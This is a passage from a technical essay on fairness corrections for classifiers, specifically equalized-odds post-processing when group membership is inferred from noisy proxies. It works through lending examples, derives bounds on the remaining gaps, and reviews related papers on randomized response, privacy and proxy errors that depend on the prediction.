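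Awasthi and colleagues attribute the growth of the five gaps to finite samples. Their evidence is that even the correction fitted with true gender sometimes widened a gap, which cannot happen when the probabilities are exact. The tables contain one such case, the false positive gap for cannabis, which rose from 0.052 to 0.077 with true gender and to 0.073 with guessed gender.

That point isn't conclusive, because for the other four drugs the correction with true gender did narrow the gap that the proxy widened. Better evidence for the explanation is that, in all five cases, the gap that grew is the one measured on fewer people. Cannabis is the only one of the five drugs that most people had used, so fewer people count toward its false positive gap, while for the other four fewer count toward the true positive gap.

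The test batch was small enough for chance to matter a great deal. It held about 628 people, of whom about 180 had used LSD, or roughly 90 of each gender. If the classifier caught around half of the users and treated men and women identically, chance alone would still produce an average gap of about 0.06. The reported gap for LSD was 0.076 before the correction, so little of it may have been real. The 200 splits do not solve this problem, because every split divides the same 1,885 people.

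Except for cannabis and nicotine, the false positive gaps for the common drugs are estimated from more people, and all seven of these gaps shrank. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a proxy that is wrong 40% of the time can still help.

Sampling error also seems to have made the correction add more error than the theory suggests. In the running example, with a flip rate of 0.4, the lender's correction adds 23% as much error as the full correction. For the nine common drugs, the correction with guessed gender added between 32% (cannabis) and 80% (nicotine) as much error as the correction with true gender, and for LSD it added more than half as much while the true positive gap grew. A likely reason is that a program fitted on 628 records also equalizes differences between the proxy groups that arose by chance, which adds mistakes without closing any real gap. An organization with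 a very noisy proxy and a few hundred records should expect the correction to add more error and close less of the gap than the theorems suggest.

In the simulation where badly served users leave, Hashimoto and colleagues' alternative was distributionally robust training, which minimizes the worst-case error over populations close to the observed one. Awasthi and colleagues consider the correction more trustworthy when a proxy is available and its assumptions hold.

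## Fitting and applying the correction with the same proxy

A lender that lacks the true group for its old records usually lacks it for new applicants too. For example, a bank that isn't allowed to ask about race uses the same surname model or vendor to fit the correction and to apply it. Awasthi and colleagues leave this case to future work. Under conditional independence, the correction still never widens a gap between the true groups, but it closes less of the gap than it would if the lender applied it using the true group. The lender sees no gap in its own records because they use the proxy.

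### The running example with the proxy used twice

The lender fits the correction as before, with a proxy that is wrong for 20% of people, and gets the same four probabilities. A yes in proxy group 0 stays a yes with probability 0.973, a no in proxy group 1 becomes a yes with probability 0.204, and all other decisions stay the same. But the lender now uses each new applicant's proxy group to look up the probability. If 10,000 new applicants resemble the old ones, the approvals are as follows.

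| Recorded group and true group | Would repay: people | Approved before → after | Would default: people | Approved before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded 0, truly 0 | 2,000 | 1,800 → 1,752 | 2,000 | 800 → 779 |
| Recorded 0, truly 1 | 500 | 400 → 389 | 500 | 50 → 49 |
| Recorded 1, truly 0 | 500 | 450 → 460 | 500 | 200 → 261 |
| Recorded 1, truly 1 | 2,000 | 1,600 → 1,681 | 2,000 | 200 → 566 |

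After the correction, each proxy group has a true positive rate of 0.857 and a false positive rate of 0.331, so both proxy-measured gaps are exactly zero. The true groups still differ, with true positive rates of 0.885 in group 0 and 0.828 in group 1, and false positive rates of 0.416 and 0.246. The true gap fell from 0.100 to 0.057 for true positive rates and from 0.300 to 0.170 for false positive rates.

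People whom the proxy misclassifies get the correction meant for the other group. A reliable borrower from group 1 recorded in group 0 has a 77.9% chance of a loan, down from 80% before the correction. A future defaulter from group 0 recorded in group 1 has a 52.2% chance, up from 40%. This second effect raises group 0's overall false positive rate from 0.400 to 0.416, which works against the aim of bringing the two groups together. The gap still narrows because group 1's rate rises much more.

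The error is 0.237, this time exactly what the lender predicts from its file. The prediction is exact because the error depends only on the label and the final decision, and the lender applies the probabilities to the same proxy groups it fitted them on. The lender's estimate of its fairness, however, is wrong. In Awasthi and colleagues' counterexample, noise raised the error from 0.400 to 0.407, but the error is 0.395 when the lender uses the proxy for both fitting and applying the correction, so the counterexample no longer holds.

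### Why the measured gap is zero

A proxy-measured gap normally equals 1 − F times the true gap, so a lender that knows F can divide by 1 − F to recover the true gap. For the corrected classifier, Ŷ, this gives 0 / 0.6 = 0, but the true gap is not zero. The rule requires conditional independence, which holds for the given classifier, Ỹ, but not for Ŷ, because Ŷ's decisions depend on the proxy. Among reliable borrowers who truly belong to group 0, Ŷ approves 87.6% of those recorded in group 0 and 92% of those recorded in group 1.

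Even a lender that assigned people to groups by coin toss would measure no gap after the correction.

A lender can measure the remaining gaps more accurately in two ways. If it knows its flip rates, it can use them to rescale the gap measured before the correction, which recovers the given classifier's true rates, and then calculate how the four probabilities change each true group's rates. In the example, this gives gaps of 0.057 and 0.170. It can also audit with a second proxy whose errors, within each label and true group, are unrelated to the first proxy's errors and to the given classifier's predictions. For example, a company might correct with a guess of sex based on height and audit with a guess based on first name. If the second proxy is also wrong 20% of the time, the audit shows gaps of 0.034 and 0.102, which are too small, but dividing them by 0.6 now gives the right answer.

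### How much of the gap can remain

No published paper seems to state a bound for this case, but one follows from the same assumptions. Because the derivation is original, every step appears below. The derivation also covers the case where the proxy for new applicants differs from the one in the old records.

As before, fix a label y and let D = H(y, 0) − H(y, 1). Let c₀ and c₁ be the contaminated shares in the records used for fitting, and let R₀ and R₁ be the given classifier's rates in the proxy groups. Let d₀ and d₁ be how much a yes from the given classifier raises the final chance of a loan under each group's treatment. Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the flip rates of the proxy the lender uses on new applicants.

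The program gives both proxy groups the same final rate, q. People whom the given classifier approves at rate r therefore end up with rate q + d₀(r − R₀) under group 0's treatment and q + d₁(r − R₁) under group 1's. Substituting R₀ = H(y, 0) − c₀D and R₁ = H(y, 1) + c₁D gives four rates:

- true group 0, treated as group 0: q + d₀c₀D
- true group 0, treated as group 1: q + d₁(1 − c₁)D
- true group 1, treated as group 0: q − d₀(1 − c₀)D
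- true group 1, treated as group 1: q − d₁c₁D

A share δ₀ of group 0 and a share δ₁ of group 1 get the wrong treatment. Conditional independence ensures that the given classifier approves these people at the same rate as the rest of their true group, so each group's final rate is a weighted average of its two lines. Subtracting the averages gives

new true gap = |d₀ · [(1 − δ₀)c₀ + δ₁(1 − c₀)] + d₁ · [δ₀(1 − c₁) + (1 − δ₁)c₁]| · old true gap.

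Neither bracket can be negative, and d₀ and d₁ lie between −1 and 1. The multiplier is therefore at most the sum of the brackets, which simplifies to

new true gap ≤ [1 − (1 − F)(1 − δ₀ − δ₁)] · old true gap.

If the lender knows each new applicant's true group, δ₀ and δ₁ are zero and the limit is F, as in Awasthi and colleagues' theorem. If the lender uses the same proxy to fit and apply the correction, δ₀ and δ₁ equal γ₀ and γ₁. In the running example, the limit is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the share that remains is 0.566.

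| Fitted with | Applied with | True positive gap | False positive gap | Error | Limit on the share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True group | True group | 0 | 0 | 0.260 | 0 |
| Proxy | True group | 0.035 | 0.106 | 0.239 | 0.40 |
| True group | Proxy | 0.033 | 0.099 | 0.258 | 0.40 |
| Proxy | Proxy | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.237 | 0.64 |

The third row could describe a regulator that fits the correction on self-reported race and a lender that applies it using guessed race. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* contains a similar example for demographic parity. A feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first group and between 0.5 and 1 in the second. The best fair predictor that uses the true group gives both groups the same distribution of outputs. If it receives each person's most probable group instead, half of the second group gets an output of at least 0.625, compared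 with a quarter of the first.

With the same proxy at both stages, (1 − F)(1 − γ₀ − γ₁) is the squared correlation between the proxy and the true group among people with that label, and the correction must remove at least this fraction of the gap. In the example the correlation is 0.6, so the correction removes at least 36% of the gap. Because the correlation is squared, a correction based on a weak proxy may remove very little. If group 1 makes up only a tenth of the people with a given label, the same 20% flip rate gives a correlation of about 0.41, and up to 83% of the gap can remain.

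The square also prevents harm from a proxy that is negatively correlated with group membership. If a vendor swaps the codes for men and women in both the old records and the new ones, the correction does no harm, because it still gives each person the treatment fitted for people with the same code. If only one of the two files has swapped codes, the correction can do harm, because (1 − F)(1 − δ₀ − δ₁) is then negative and the limit exceeds 1.

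Using the proxy both to fit and to apply the correction also gives the lender a weaker guarantee. When it applied the correction with the true group, it knew that the true gap would shrink by at least the gap in its file. Now it knows only that the true gap will shrink by at least 1 − γ₀ − γ₁ times the gap in its file, and it can't calculate that amount without the flip rates.

### When equal rates between proxy groups are real

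Mozannar and colleagues prove that, under randomized response, a classifier that ignores the reported group satisfies equalized odds between the reported groups if and only if it satisfies it between the true groups. A lender using such a classifier can therefore trust a measured gap of zero. With two groups, this follows because the factor 1 − F is never zero when people tell the truth more than half the time. With more groups, each reported group's rate is a weighted average of the true groups' rates. The matrix of weights is invertible and each of its rows sums to 1, so if all the reported groups have the same rate, all the true groups must have that rate too. The result also holds for several other fairness criteria, including demographic parity and equal accuracy.

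A classifier that uses the reported group can break the equivalence in either direction, and Mozannar and colleagues construct an example of each. Suppose that group 1 makes up a tenth of the people with a given label and that 80% of reports are true. In the first example, the classifier approves each person whose report is true with probability 0.625, and no one else. It approves half of each true group, but 61% of reported group 0 and 19% of reported group 1.

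In the second example, which is worse, the measured gap is zero, but the classifier approves 56% of group 0 and nobody from group 1. In each reported group, it approves only members of the true group that is in the majority there, and it approves enough of them to make up half of the reported group. Group 0 is the majority in both, including reported group 1, where 69% of people actually belong to group 0.

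To do this, a classifier needs features that reveal the true group. A correction that uses only a yes-or-no prediction and a proxy doesn't have such features, and the bound above shows that it can't do this kind of damage under conditional independence. The example is therefore a stronger warning for lenders that train a new model with the noisy group as an input than for those that correct an existing classifier.

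### Correcting for a known flip rate

Mozannar and colleagues use the known flip rate of randomized response to modify the linear program, so that it equalizes the rates between the true groups. A member of group a receives their own group's treatment with probability 1 − γ and the other group's with probability γ, so the average chance of a loan for someone in group a with given prediction ỹ is

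p̄(ỹ, a) = (1 − γ) · p(ỹ, a) + γ · p(ỹ, a′),

where a′ is the other group. The modified program puts these averages into the equalized-odds constraints in place of p, and replaces the rates between the reported groups with the true rates recovered by inverting the matrix. The probabilities p that the lender will actually use must still lie between 0 and 1.

In the running example, the solution keeps a yes in proxy group 0 with probability 0.939 and reverses a no in proxy group 1 with probability 0.469, more than twice as often as the ordinary program does. Both true groups end up with a true positive rate of 0.865 and a false positive rate of 0.437. The error is 0.286, compared with 0.260 when the lender knows everyone's group, so keeping group membership private adds 254 mistakes per 10,000 decisions. A fifth of group 0 receives the generous treatment meant for group 1, so the lender has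 to make that treatment even more generous to equalize the rates.

An auditor who compared the proxy groups would measure gaps of 0.078 and 0.235, both in favor of proxy group 1, and conclude that this classifier is unfair. The classifier from the ordinary program would pass the same audit, even though its true gaps are 0.057 and 0.170.

| Flip rate | Ordinary program: share of each gap that remains | Ordinary program: error | Modified program: error, with no true gap |
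|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.249 | 0.270 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 0.237 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 0.225 | 0.311 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 0.213 | 0.360 |

As the noise grows, the ordinary program becomes more accurate but less fair. The modified program stays fair but loses accuracy, and near a flip rate of one half its error is close to 0.5, no better than refusing everyone.

Mozannar and colleagues use the modified program as the second step of a longer procedure. They first use half the data to train a model that takes the features but not the reported group as input, and limit its gaps between the reported groups. They then use the other half to fit the correction with the modified program. They prove that the remaining true gap shrinks with the square root of the number of records, however complex the model is. The constant in this guarantee is so large that, in the running example, ensuring a gap below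 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 300 million records. Sampling error in practice is much smaller than the guarantee suggests. With 10,000 records, the recovered true positive gap of the given classifier has a standard error of about 0.017.

They tested the procedure on the Adult dataset's 48,842 records, using gender as the sensitive attribute and a logistic regression to predict whether income exceeded $50,000. Over ten random splits, the full procedure left smaller gaps than the first step alone at every privacy level, but it was less accurate. The accuracy loss shrank as the privacy protection weakened. They added the noise themselves, which guaranteed conditional independence.

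### Does knowing the true group make it simple?

Mozannar and colleagues remark that knowing the true group at decision time makes the problem considerably simpler. Their remark relies on their equivalence result: if the corrected classifier ignores the proxy, closing the gap between the proxy groups is enough to close the true gap.

That reasoning is correct, but the ordinary program doesn't close the gap between the proxy groups in this setting. Its probabilities would equalize the proxy groups if the lender applied them by proxy. When the lender applies them by true group in the running example, the proxy-measured gaps are still 0.021 and 0.064, and the true gaps are 0.035 and 0.106.

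If a lender knows the flip rate, also knowing the true group lets it close both true gaps at an error of 0.260 instead of 0.286.

### Randomized response in practice

Randomized response was designed for surveys, where a person's answer has no consequences for them. In the modified program, a refused applicant who reports group 1 has a 46.9% chance of having the decision reversed, while one who reports group 0 has no chance. Applicants who learn this have a reason to report group 1 regardless of the random device's instruction. If they did, the lender would no longer know the flip rate. A device could randomize a verified record instead, but somebody would have to hold that record.

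More groups also make the noise worse. At the running example's ε of about 1.39, a report is true 80% of the time with two groups but 44% with six.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses randomized response with six racial and ethnic categories. About 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. The company randomizes these answers, combines them with BISG estimates, and computes fairness measures under encryption, so that the team with the demographic data and the ranking team never see each other's data. It doesn't use the results to change any individual ranking, so it avoids the false zero that comes from correcting and measuring with the same proxy. Osoba and colleagues also ruled out storing a table of deliberately falsified race labels, because it could leave a lasting association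 between members and a race. A lender that kept its applicants' randomized reports on file would create such a table.

LinkedIn judged its survey sample too small and too self-selected to use alone. According to Mozannar and colleagues, such a sample would still produce correct gaps if, within each label and true group, a person's choice to answer were unrelated to the classifier's prediction. This is the conditional independence condition again, applied to nonresponse instead of proxy error.

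Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, conclude that noise in the sensitive attribute can make classifiers fairer. This seems to contradict the table above, but they train a classifier on records with noisy group labels and don't correct it afterwards. The results probably differ because a model can't rely as heavily on a group label that is often wrong, whereas a correction needs that label to work. For a two-valued attribute, they derive the noise that minimizes the difference in label rates between the reported groups while keeping the data useful. In their experiments, this noise reduced unfairness more than existing local privacy methods, including randomized response, with similar accuracy. These experiments are better evidence of fairness than the minimized difference, because any noise shrinks differences between reported groups.

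### Noise added by a trusted party

In Jagielski and colleagues' correction, a trusted party that holds the true groups adds noise to the counts used in the linear program instead of to each person's answer. In the running example, with 10,000 records and the same ε of 1.39, this noise changes each count by 1.4 people on average, while randomized response puts 2,000 people in the wrong group.

The guarantee is stronger. With 95% confidence, neither gap in the records exceeds 0.012, and the error is within 0.018 of what it would be without noise. But people have to trust the party that holds the true groups, and the lender needs the true group of each new applicant.

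Jagielski and colleagues point out that encryption alone would not be enough. It lets a lender and a regulator compute a model together without showing each other their data, but the finished model can still reveal that data. A support vector machine, for instance, consists of some of its training records. If race is one of the features, anyone who has the model can read the race of the people in those records.

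*Where to Intervene?*, a benchmark from July 2026, studies another form of central privacy, in which developers train on artificial records generated under differential privacy. It reports that equalized-odds post-processing behaved stably across privacy levels, and that post-processing was the most reliable of the approaches compared. A variant that also tries to keep scores calibrated was much less predictable. The noise in such data can affect every column, so these results don't show how the correction behaves when only the group labels are wrong.

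### Methods that need no group for new people

Some methods avoid the problem by not using the group in decisions. Jagielski and colleagues' second algorithm trains a new model under a fairness constraint, adding noise during training, and the finished model needs only features. Its unfairness falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of records, which is slower than the first algorithm's rate of one over the number of records.

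*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) presents LinearPost, which corrects an existing model instead. LinearPost trains a second model to estimate, from a person's features, the probability of each combination of group and label. For each possible decision, it adds a penalty to the expected loss, then picks the decision with the lowest total. The penalty is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with weights chosen by a linear program.

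| Method | Needed for fitting | Needed for each new person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, proxy used twice | Label, prediction, proxy | Prediction, proxy |
| Mozannar and colleagues, modified program | Label, prediction, proxy with a known flip rate | Prediction, proxy with the same flip rate |
| Jagielski and colleagues, correction | Label, prediction, true group held by a trusted party | Prediction, true group |
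| Jagielski and colleagues, training | Label, features, true group held by a trusted party | Features |
| Xian and Zhao, LinearPost | Label, features and true group for the same people, plus features for others | Features |

LinearPost doesn't assume conditional independence. The true gap that remains depends on how well the second model is calibrated. If the model gives people with the same scores a 30% chance of being reliable borrowers from group 1, about 30% of them should be. The model doesn't need to guess any individual's group correctly. The method takes no group label as an input, though a regulator might reasonably ask whether a decision based on an estimated probability of being Black differs much from one based on race.

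The main obstacle is that LinearPost needs some records that contain features, label and true group together, and a developer in Bharti and colleagues' two-dataset setting has none. Bharti and colleagues therefore use worst-case bounds.

A lender that does have such records can use the same idea even if a vendor gives it only a yes or no, by treating that prediction and the proxy as the only two features. The linear program is then the same as Mozannar and colleagues' modified program, except that the lender counts how often each combination of label, true group, prediction and proxy occurs instead of deriving these shares from a known flip rate. In the running example, this would reach the same error of 0.286 with no true gap. It would also work for a proxy based on addresses, whose errors do depend on the prediction. But some of the sixteen combinations are rare, so with a few hundred records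 the lender would face the same sampling problems as in the drug survey.

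## What happens when proxy errors depend on the prediction

An address-based proxy often has different error rates for refused and approved people, even among those with the same label and true group. Conditional independence then fails, and the correction may widen a gap between groups. Awasthi and colleagues give a counterexample in which this happens even though the proxy is right for 98.7% of people.

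### A counterexample with 525 wrong labels

Suppose 40,000 people apply for a loan, with 10,000 in each combination of label (repays or defaults) and true group. The given classifier never approves an applicant who would default. It approves 65% of those who would repay in group 0 and 60% in group 1, so the true gap between groups is 0.05 in true positive rates and zero in false positive rates.

The proxy's only errors are among the 3,500 reliable borrowers in group 0 whom the classifier refused. It puts 15% of them in group 1, which is 525 people, or about 5% of the reliable borrowers in group 0.

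| Reliable borrowers | Approved | Refused | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group 0 | 6,500 | 3,500 | 0.650 |
| True group 1 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.600 |
| Proxy group 0 | 6,500 | 2,975 | 0.686 |
| Proxy group 1 | 6,000 | 4,525 | 0.570 |

Each misplaced person removes a refusal from group 0's count and adds one to group 1's. This distorts both rates, so the gap appears to be 0.116, more than twice its true size.

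The classifier approves no defaulters, so equal false positive rates require the program to reverse refusals equally often in both groups. Reversing none gives the lowest loss, so the program must close the whole measured gap in true positive rates by withdrawing approvals in group 0. It keeps each approval there with probability 0.570 / 0.686 = 0.83, compared with 0.92 if it had used the true groups.

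When the lender applies this correction to the true groups, the true positive rate in group 0 falls from 0.65 to 0.54, while group 1 stays at 0.60. The gap changes from 0.05 in favor of group 0 to 0.06 in favor of group 1. About 1,100 reliable borrowers lose their loans, although withdrawing 500 would have closed the gap. The error rises from 0.188 to 0.215, compared with 0.200 for the correction fitted with the true group. Keeping the original classifier would have been both fairer and more accurate.

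The problem is that the proxy's errors depend on the prediction, not how many errors there are. If the proxy had mislabeled 525 randomly chosen reliable borrowers from group 0, the correction would have left a gap of only 0.0025.

The lender also would not notice the harm if it used the same proxy to apply and audit the correction. Everyone the proxy misplaced was refused, and the correction leaves refusals unchanged in both groups, so the decisions are the same as before. The audit would then show a true positive rate of 0.570 in both proxy groups.

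How much harm the correction does depends on how many of the refused reliable borrowers in group 0 the proxy misplaces.

| Share misplaced | Measured gap | Share of group 0's approvals kept | True gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 92% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.072 | 89% | 0.021 |
| 10% | 0.094 | 86% | 0.041 |
| 15% | 0.116 | 83% | 0.060 |
| 30% | 0.183 | 75% | 0.114 |
| 50% | 0.277 | 65% | 0.179 |

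In every row after the first, the remaining gap favors group 1. The correction overshoots, but it leaves a larger gap than before only when the proxy misplaces more than about 12% of these people. The guarantee therefore requires the assumption, but violating it does not always cause harm.

A classifier that is already fair has no such margin. If it approved 60% of reliable borrowers in both groups and the proxy misplaced 15% of the refused ones in group 0, the lender would measure a gap of 0.072. Correcting for that gap would create a true gap of 0.068.

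### Why the correction overshoots

The subtraction behind the earlier bound still works without conditional independence. Here R₀ and R₁ are again the approval rates in the two proxy groups, and d₀ and d₁ are how much a yes raises the final chance of a loan. If the lender applies the correction with the true group,

new true gap = |d₀ · [H(y, 0) − R₀] − d₁ · [H(y, 1) − R₁]|.

The two brackets are the lender's errors in measuring the two rates. Under conditional independence, they equal c₀ and −c₁ times the true gap, so the new gap can't exceed F times the old one. Without that assumption, the brackets have no fixed relation to the true gap and can be large even when the gap is zero.

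If the correction changes few decisions, then d₀ and d₁ are close to 1, and the new gap is roughly the true gap minus the measured one. In the counterexample this gives 0.05 − 0.116 = −0.066, close to the exact −0.060. As a rule of thumb, the correction shrinks the true gap if the measured gap has the same sign and is less than twice as large.

The original running example, with 2,500 people in each row, shows how far the measured gap can be from the true gap. The proxy assigns 500 of the 2,500 reliable borrowers in each group to the wrong group, a flip rate of 0.2. In the table, only the choice of those 500 changes, and the proxy's errors among defaulters stay random. Positive gaps favor group 0, and the true gap before the correction is +0.100.

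| Approved, of the 500 misplaced from group 0 | Approved, of the 500 misplaced from group 1 | Measured true positive gap | True positive gap after correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 400 | +0.060 | +0.035 | 0.239 |
| 250 | 500 | +0.300 | −0.163 | 0.252 |
| 450 | 325 | 0 | +0.087 | 0.246 |
| 500 | 0 | −0.300 | +0.286 | 0.300 |

The first row uses the conditionally independent proxy from earlier sections. In the second row, the gap looks three times too large, and the correction takes so many loans from group 0 that group 1 ends up further ahead than group 0 was. In the third row, the gap doesn't show up in the proxy data, and the correction narrows it slightly, but only as a side effect of narrowing the other gap. In the last row, the favored group looks disadvantaged, so the correction nearly triples the true gap.

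All four proxies have the same flip rates, so a vendor could truthfully report 80% accuracy for both groups with any of them.

### How a proxy comes to track the prediction

Proxy errors can depend on the prediction most simply when the group predictor and the classifier use the same feature. Suppose that incomes are higher on average in group 0, and that both the group predictor and the loan classifier rely on income. The group predictor tends to put low-income members of group 0 in group 1, and the classifier tends to refuse those same people. The group predictor also tends to put high-income members of group 1 in group 0, and the classifier tends to approve them. Both kinds of error make the gap look larger, as in the second row of the table.

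Proxy errors can also make the gap look smaller than it is. This happens if members of group 0 who marry into group 1 take a new surname and gain a second income that helps them get approved, because most of the group 0 members whom a surname proxy misclassifies are then people who were approved.

Studies of real race proxies have found both patterns. According to a review by Xin and colleagues, two studies of mortgage data, from 2014 and 2018, found that regressions using BISG tended to overstate racial disparities compared with self-reported race. A 2024 study of loan approvals that judged race from images found that the proxy understated them. Another 2018 study found that the result depended on how analysts included the proxy in the regression.

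Xin and colleagues also explain why theory suggests that proxies understate disparities. In a regression that uses proxy race in place of true race, the expected coefficient for each proxy group is an average of the true groups' coefficients, weighted by each true group's share of that proxy group. This averaging brings the coefficients closer together, as mixing does with approval rates in the running example. But the calculation assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to other factors that affect the outcome, which was not true in their insurance data.

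That matters beyond lending, because Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and a New York insurance circular both contemplate inferring race when insurers don't have it. But Xin and colleagues studied audits and did not fit a correction.

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) summarizes a result by Zhu and colleagues in which the error in the measured gap is proportional to both the proxy's error and the true disparity. If this always held, a fair classifier would always look fair. The fair classifier above has a measured gap of 0.072, so such a rule needs some condition on which people the proxy assigns to the wrong group.

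### Four ways to corrupt the COMPAS and Adult data

Awasthi and colleagues also tested such errors on 6,150 COMPAS records and 9,768 Adult records by corrupting the group labels. The Adult scores came from a neural network. A score above 0.5 counted as a yes. They fitted the correction on a random half of the records using the corrupted labels, applied it to the other half using the true labels, and averaged the results over 200 runs.

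| Whose group label they flipped | Independence measure | What happened to the gaps and the error |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with probability γ | Small | Much as in the simulations under independence: the gaps grow gradually with the noise and the error falls |
| Everyone with a score within r of 0.5 | Small | Much the same |
| Misclassified people only, with probability γ | Large | The error does not fall at first; on Adult, the gaps grow sharply at moderate noise |
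| Misclassified people with a score within r of 0.5 | Large | The same |

If the group label is flipped for everyone whose score is near 0.5, the errors depend on the score, but the yes-or-no prediction carries little information about who has a wrong label. The classifier approves people just above 0.5 and refuses those just below it, so the flips fall on both sides.

Flipping the group labels of only misclassified people is the opposite case. The classifier refused every misclassified person with the positive label and approved every one with the negative label. So within each label and true group, everyone with a wrong group label has the same prediction, as in the counterexample. A real proxy is unlikely to be this extreme, but it would lean in that direction if it and the classifier tended to make errors on the same unusual people.

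The summary statistics for the two datasets help explain why Adult suffered so much more.

| | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| True positive gap of the given classifier | 0.220 | 0.071 |
| False positive gap of the given classifier | 0.196 | 0.024 |
| Smallest combination of label and group, as a share of all records | 15.7% | 3.6% |

Solving the linear program with these statistics as if they were exact reproduces the pattern. Suppose the proxy misplaces 20% of the misclassified people, which is only about 3% of everyone on Adult. The smallest combination of group and label on Adult is group 1 with the negative label. The proxy adds many wrongly approved members of group 0 to it, and they make up 31% of the people counted there. As a result, group 1's measured false positive rate is 0.55 instead of 0.40, and group 0's is 0.33 instead of 0.37.

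The program corrects for a false positive gap of 0.216, but the actual gap is 0.024. It turns nearly a third of group 0's refusals into approvals, and the actual false positive gap rises to 0.179, though the true positive gap falls from 0.071 to 0.035. The error rises from 0.147 to 0.173, which is also higher than the 0.167 that correcting with the true group labels would have given.

If the proxy instead assigned a random 20% of people to the wrong group, it would make nearly seven times as many errors, but the theorem for conditionally independent errors would still limit the gaps to 0.030 and 0.015.

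In the same calculation for COMPAS, the correction still reduces the gaps from 0.220 and 0.196 to about 0.02 and 0.06 when the proxy puts 20% of the misclassified people in the wrong group. The original gaps were large relative to the measurement errors, and no combination of label and group was very small. The danger is greatest for an organization whose classifier is already nearly fair and whose records include few people from one group with one of the labels.

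Awasthi and colleagues advise against running the correction when practitioners expect the assumption to fail. This is good advice for a classifier with small gaps, but if the gaps are as large as those on COMPAS, following it could mean giving up a real improvement. The lender would need to know roughly how the proxy errs before deciding whether to run the correction.

### A regression version with the most likely group

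*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (May 2026) proves in its appendix that a related failure can occur in models that predict a number, such as a student's grades, instead of a yes or no. The proxy is each person's most probable group given their features. Predictions can be independent of this proxy and still depend on the true group. They then violate demographic parity, which here requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, whatever the true outcomes are.

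The proof is an example with two equally large groups and a single feature that equals the outcome. In group 0, 80% of people have values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other 20% have values between 0.75 and 1. In group 1, 60% have values between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40% between 0.75 and 1. Group 0 is more probable for values up to 0.5, and group 1 is more probable above that.

The most accurate predictor that is fair between the proxy groups adds 0.3 to values up to 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from the rest. Predictions for both proxy groups are then spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. But 60% of group 1 receives a prediction below 0.55, compared with 40% of group 0.

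The proxy's errors depend on the prediction here too, because the people it assigns to the wrong group are exactly the fifth of group 0 with the highest values. The average prediction is 0.35 higher in group 1 before the correction and 0.05 higher in group 0 after it, so the correction overshoots but leaves a much smaller gap between the averages.

In the paper's simulation, substituting the most probable group for the true one barely reduced the gap between the true groups. Tests on two real datasets compared this substitution with methods that don't guess a single group for each person. One dataset covered 20,649 law students, with race as the sensitive attribute and first-year grades as the outcome. The other covered 1,994 American communities and their violent crime rates. The substitution gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and on the crime data it was worse throughout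 than FairReg, an earlier method.

These tests used a realistic proxy, a logistic regression that estimates the group from the same features the predictor uses. But the tests used the proxy both to fit the correction and to apply it, and they concern demographic parity, which ignores the label. They therefore support the general warning about shared features but don't show how large the remaining gaps would be under equalized odds.

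Like Xian and Zhao's LinearPost, the paper's proposed method, FAUST, uses the estimated probability that a person belongs to each group instead of a single guess. It can therefore distinguish a person with a 55% chance of being in group 0 from one with a 99% chance, whereas assigning each person to their most probable group would treat both the same.

### Noise in synthetic data

The results for private synthetic data look much more encouraging, but they come from a different kind of noise. *Where to Intervene?*, the July 2026 benchmark, trained three kinds of classifier on private synthetic versions of four datasets, including COMPAS and Adult, with 20 random seeds and privacy levels from ε = 0.05 (very strict) to ε = 20. Equalized-odds post-processing consistently reduced the differences in true positive rates and approval rates, and usually kept accuracy close to that of the uncorrected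 classifier.

In the main experiments, though, the correction used only correct group labels. The benchmark fitted the correction on held-out real records and tested it on others. The privacy noise affected only the training of the given classifier. The correction makes no assumption about how a classifier was trained, so it should work on one trained on distorted data, although the corrected classifier may not be very accurate.

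An additional experiment is more relevant here because it fitted the correction on synthetic records too. This change had a larger effect at strict privacy levels (ε below 1), but post-processing still brought the two differences closer to zero than the other approaches did.

Even then, the noise differs from that of a proxy. The generator measures some of the statistics linking the columns, adds noise to them, and draws artificial people from the result. No real person has a wrong group label, so there is no flip rate. The correction depends only on how accurately the synthetic records reproduce each group's approval rates, the quantities in the brackets above. A good generator can keep those rates nearly right, whereas a proxy that shares features with the classifier distorts them systematically, and adding records does not correct the distortion.

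Two choices in the evaluation also limit what it shows about equalized odds. The benchmark did not measure the gap in false positive rates, where the damage on Adult appeared. In its main comparison, post-processing beat methods that alter the training data 73% of the time and methods that alter the training procedure 79% of the time, but the benchmark used the better score of the two strongest post-processing methods in each case. These were the equalized-odds correction and reject option classification, which changes decisions only for people near the classifier's threshold. On the benchmark's artificially biased data, the equalized-odds correction typically lost more accuracy than reject option classification for a similar reduction in the gaps.

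## Bounding the remaining gap without assuming independence

A developer who has no records that contain both the label and the true group can't check whether the proxy's errors depend on the prediction. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* describes the assumptions behind most results on proxies as often too strong to hold in practice. Without assuming conditional independence, Bharti and colleagues calculate the largest true gap that fits the developer's data, then design a correction that minimizes it. The developer fits and applies the correction using the proxy, so they don't need a new person's true group.

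### What the developer knows

The designer of the proxy can count its mistakes in the dataset that records people's true groups. This gives two numbers:

U₀ = Pr[A_c = 0, A = 1], the share of all people whom the proxy wrongly puts in group 0

U₁ = Pr[A_c = 1, A = 0], the share of all people whom the proxy wrongly puts in group 1

They add up to the proxy's overall error rate. The developer doesn't know how the misplaced people divide between reliable borrowers and defaulters, or between approved and refused applicants.

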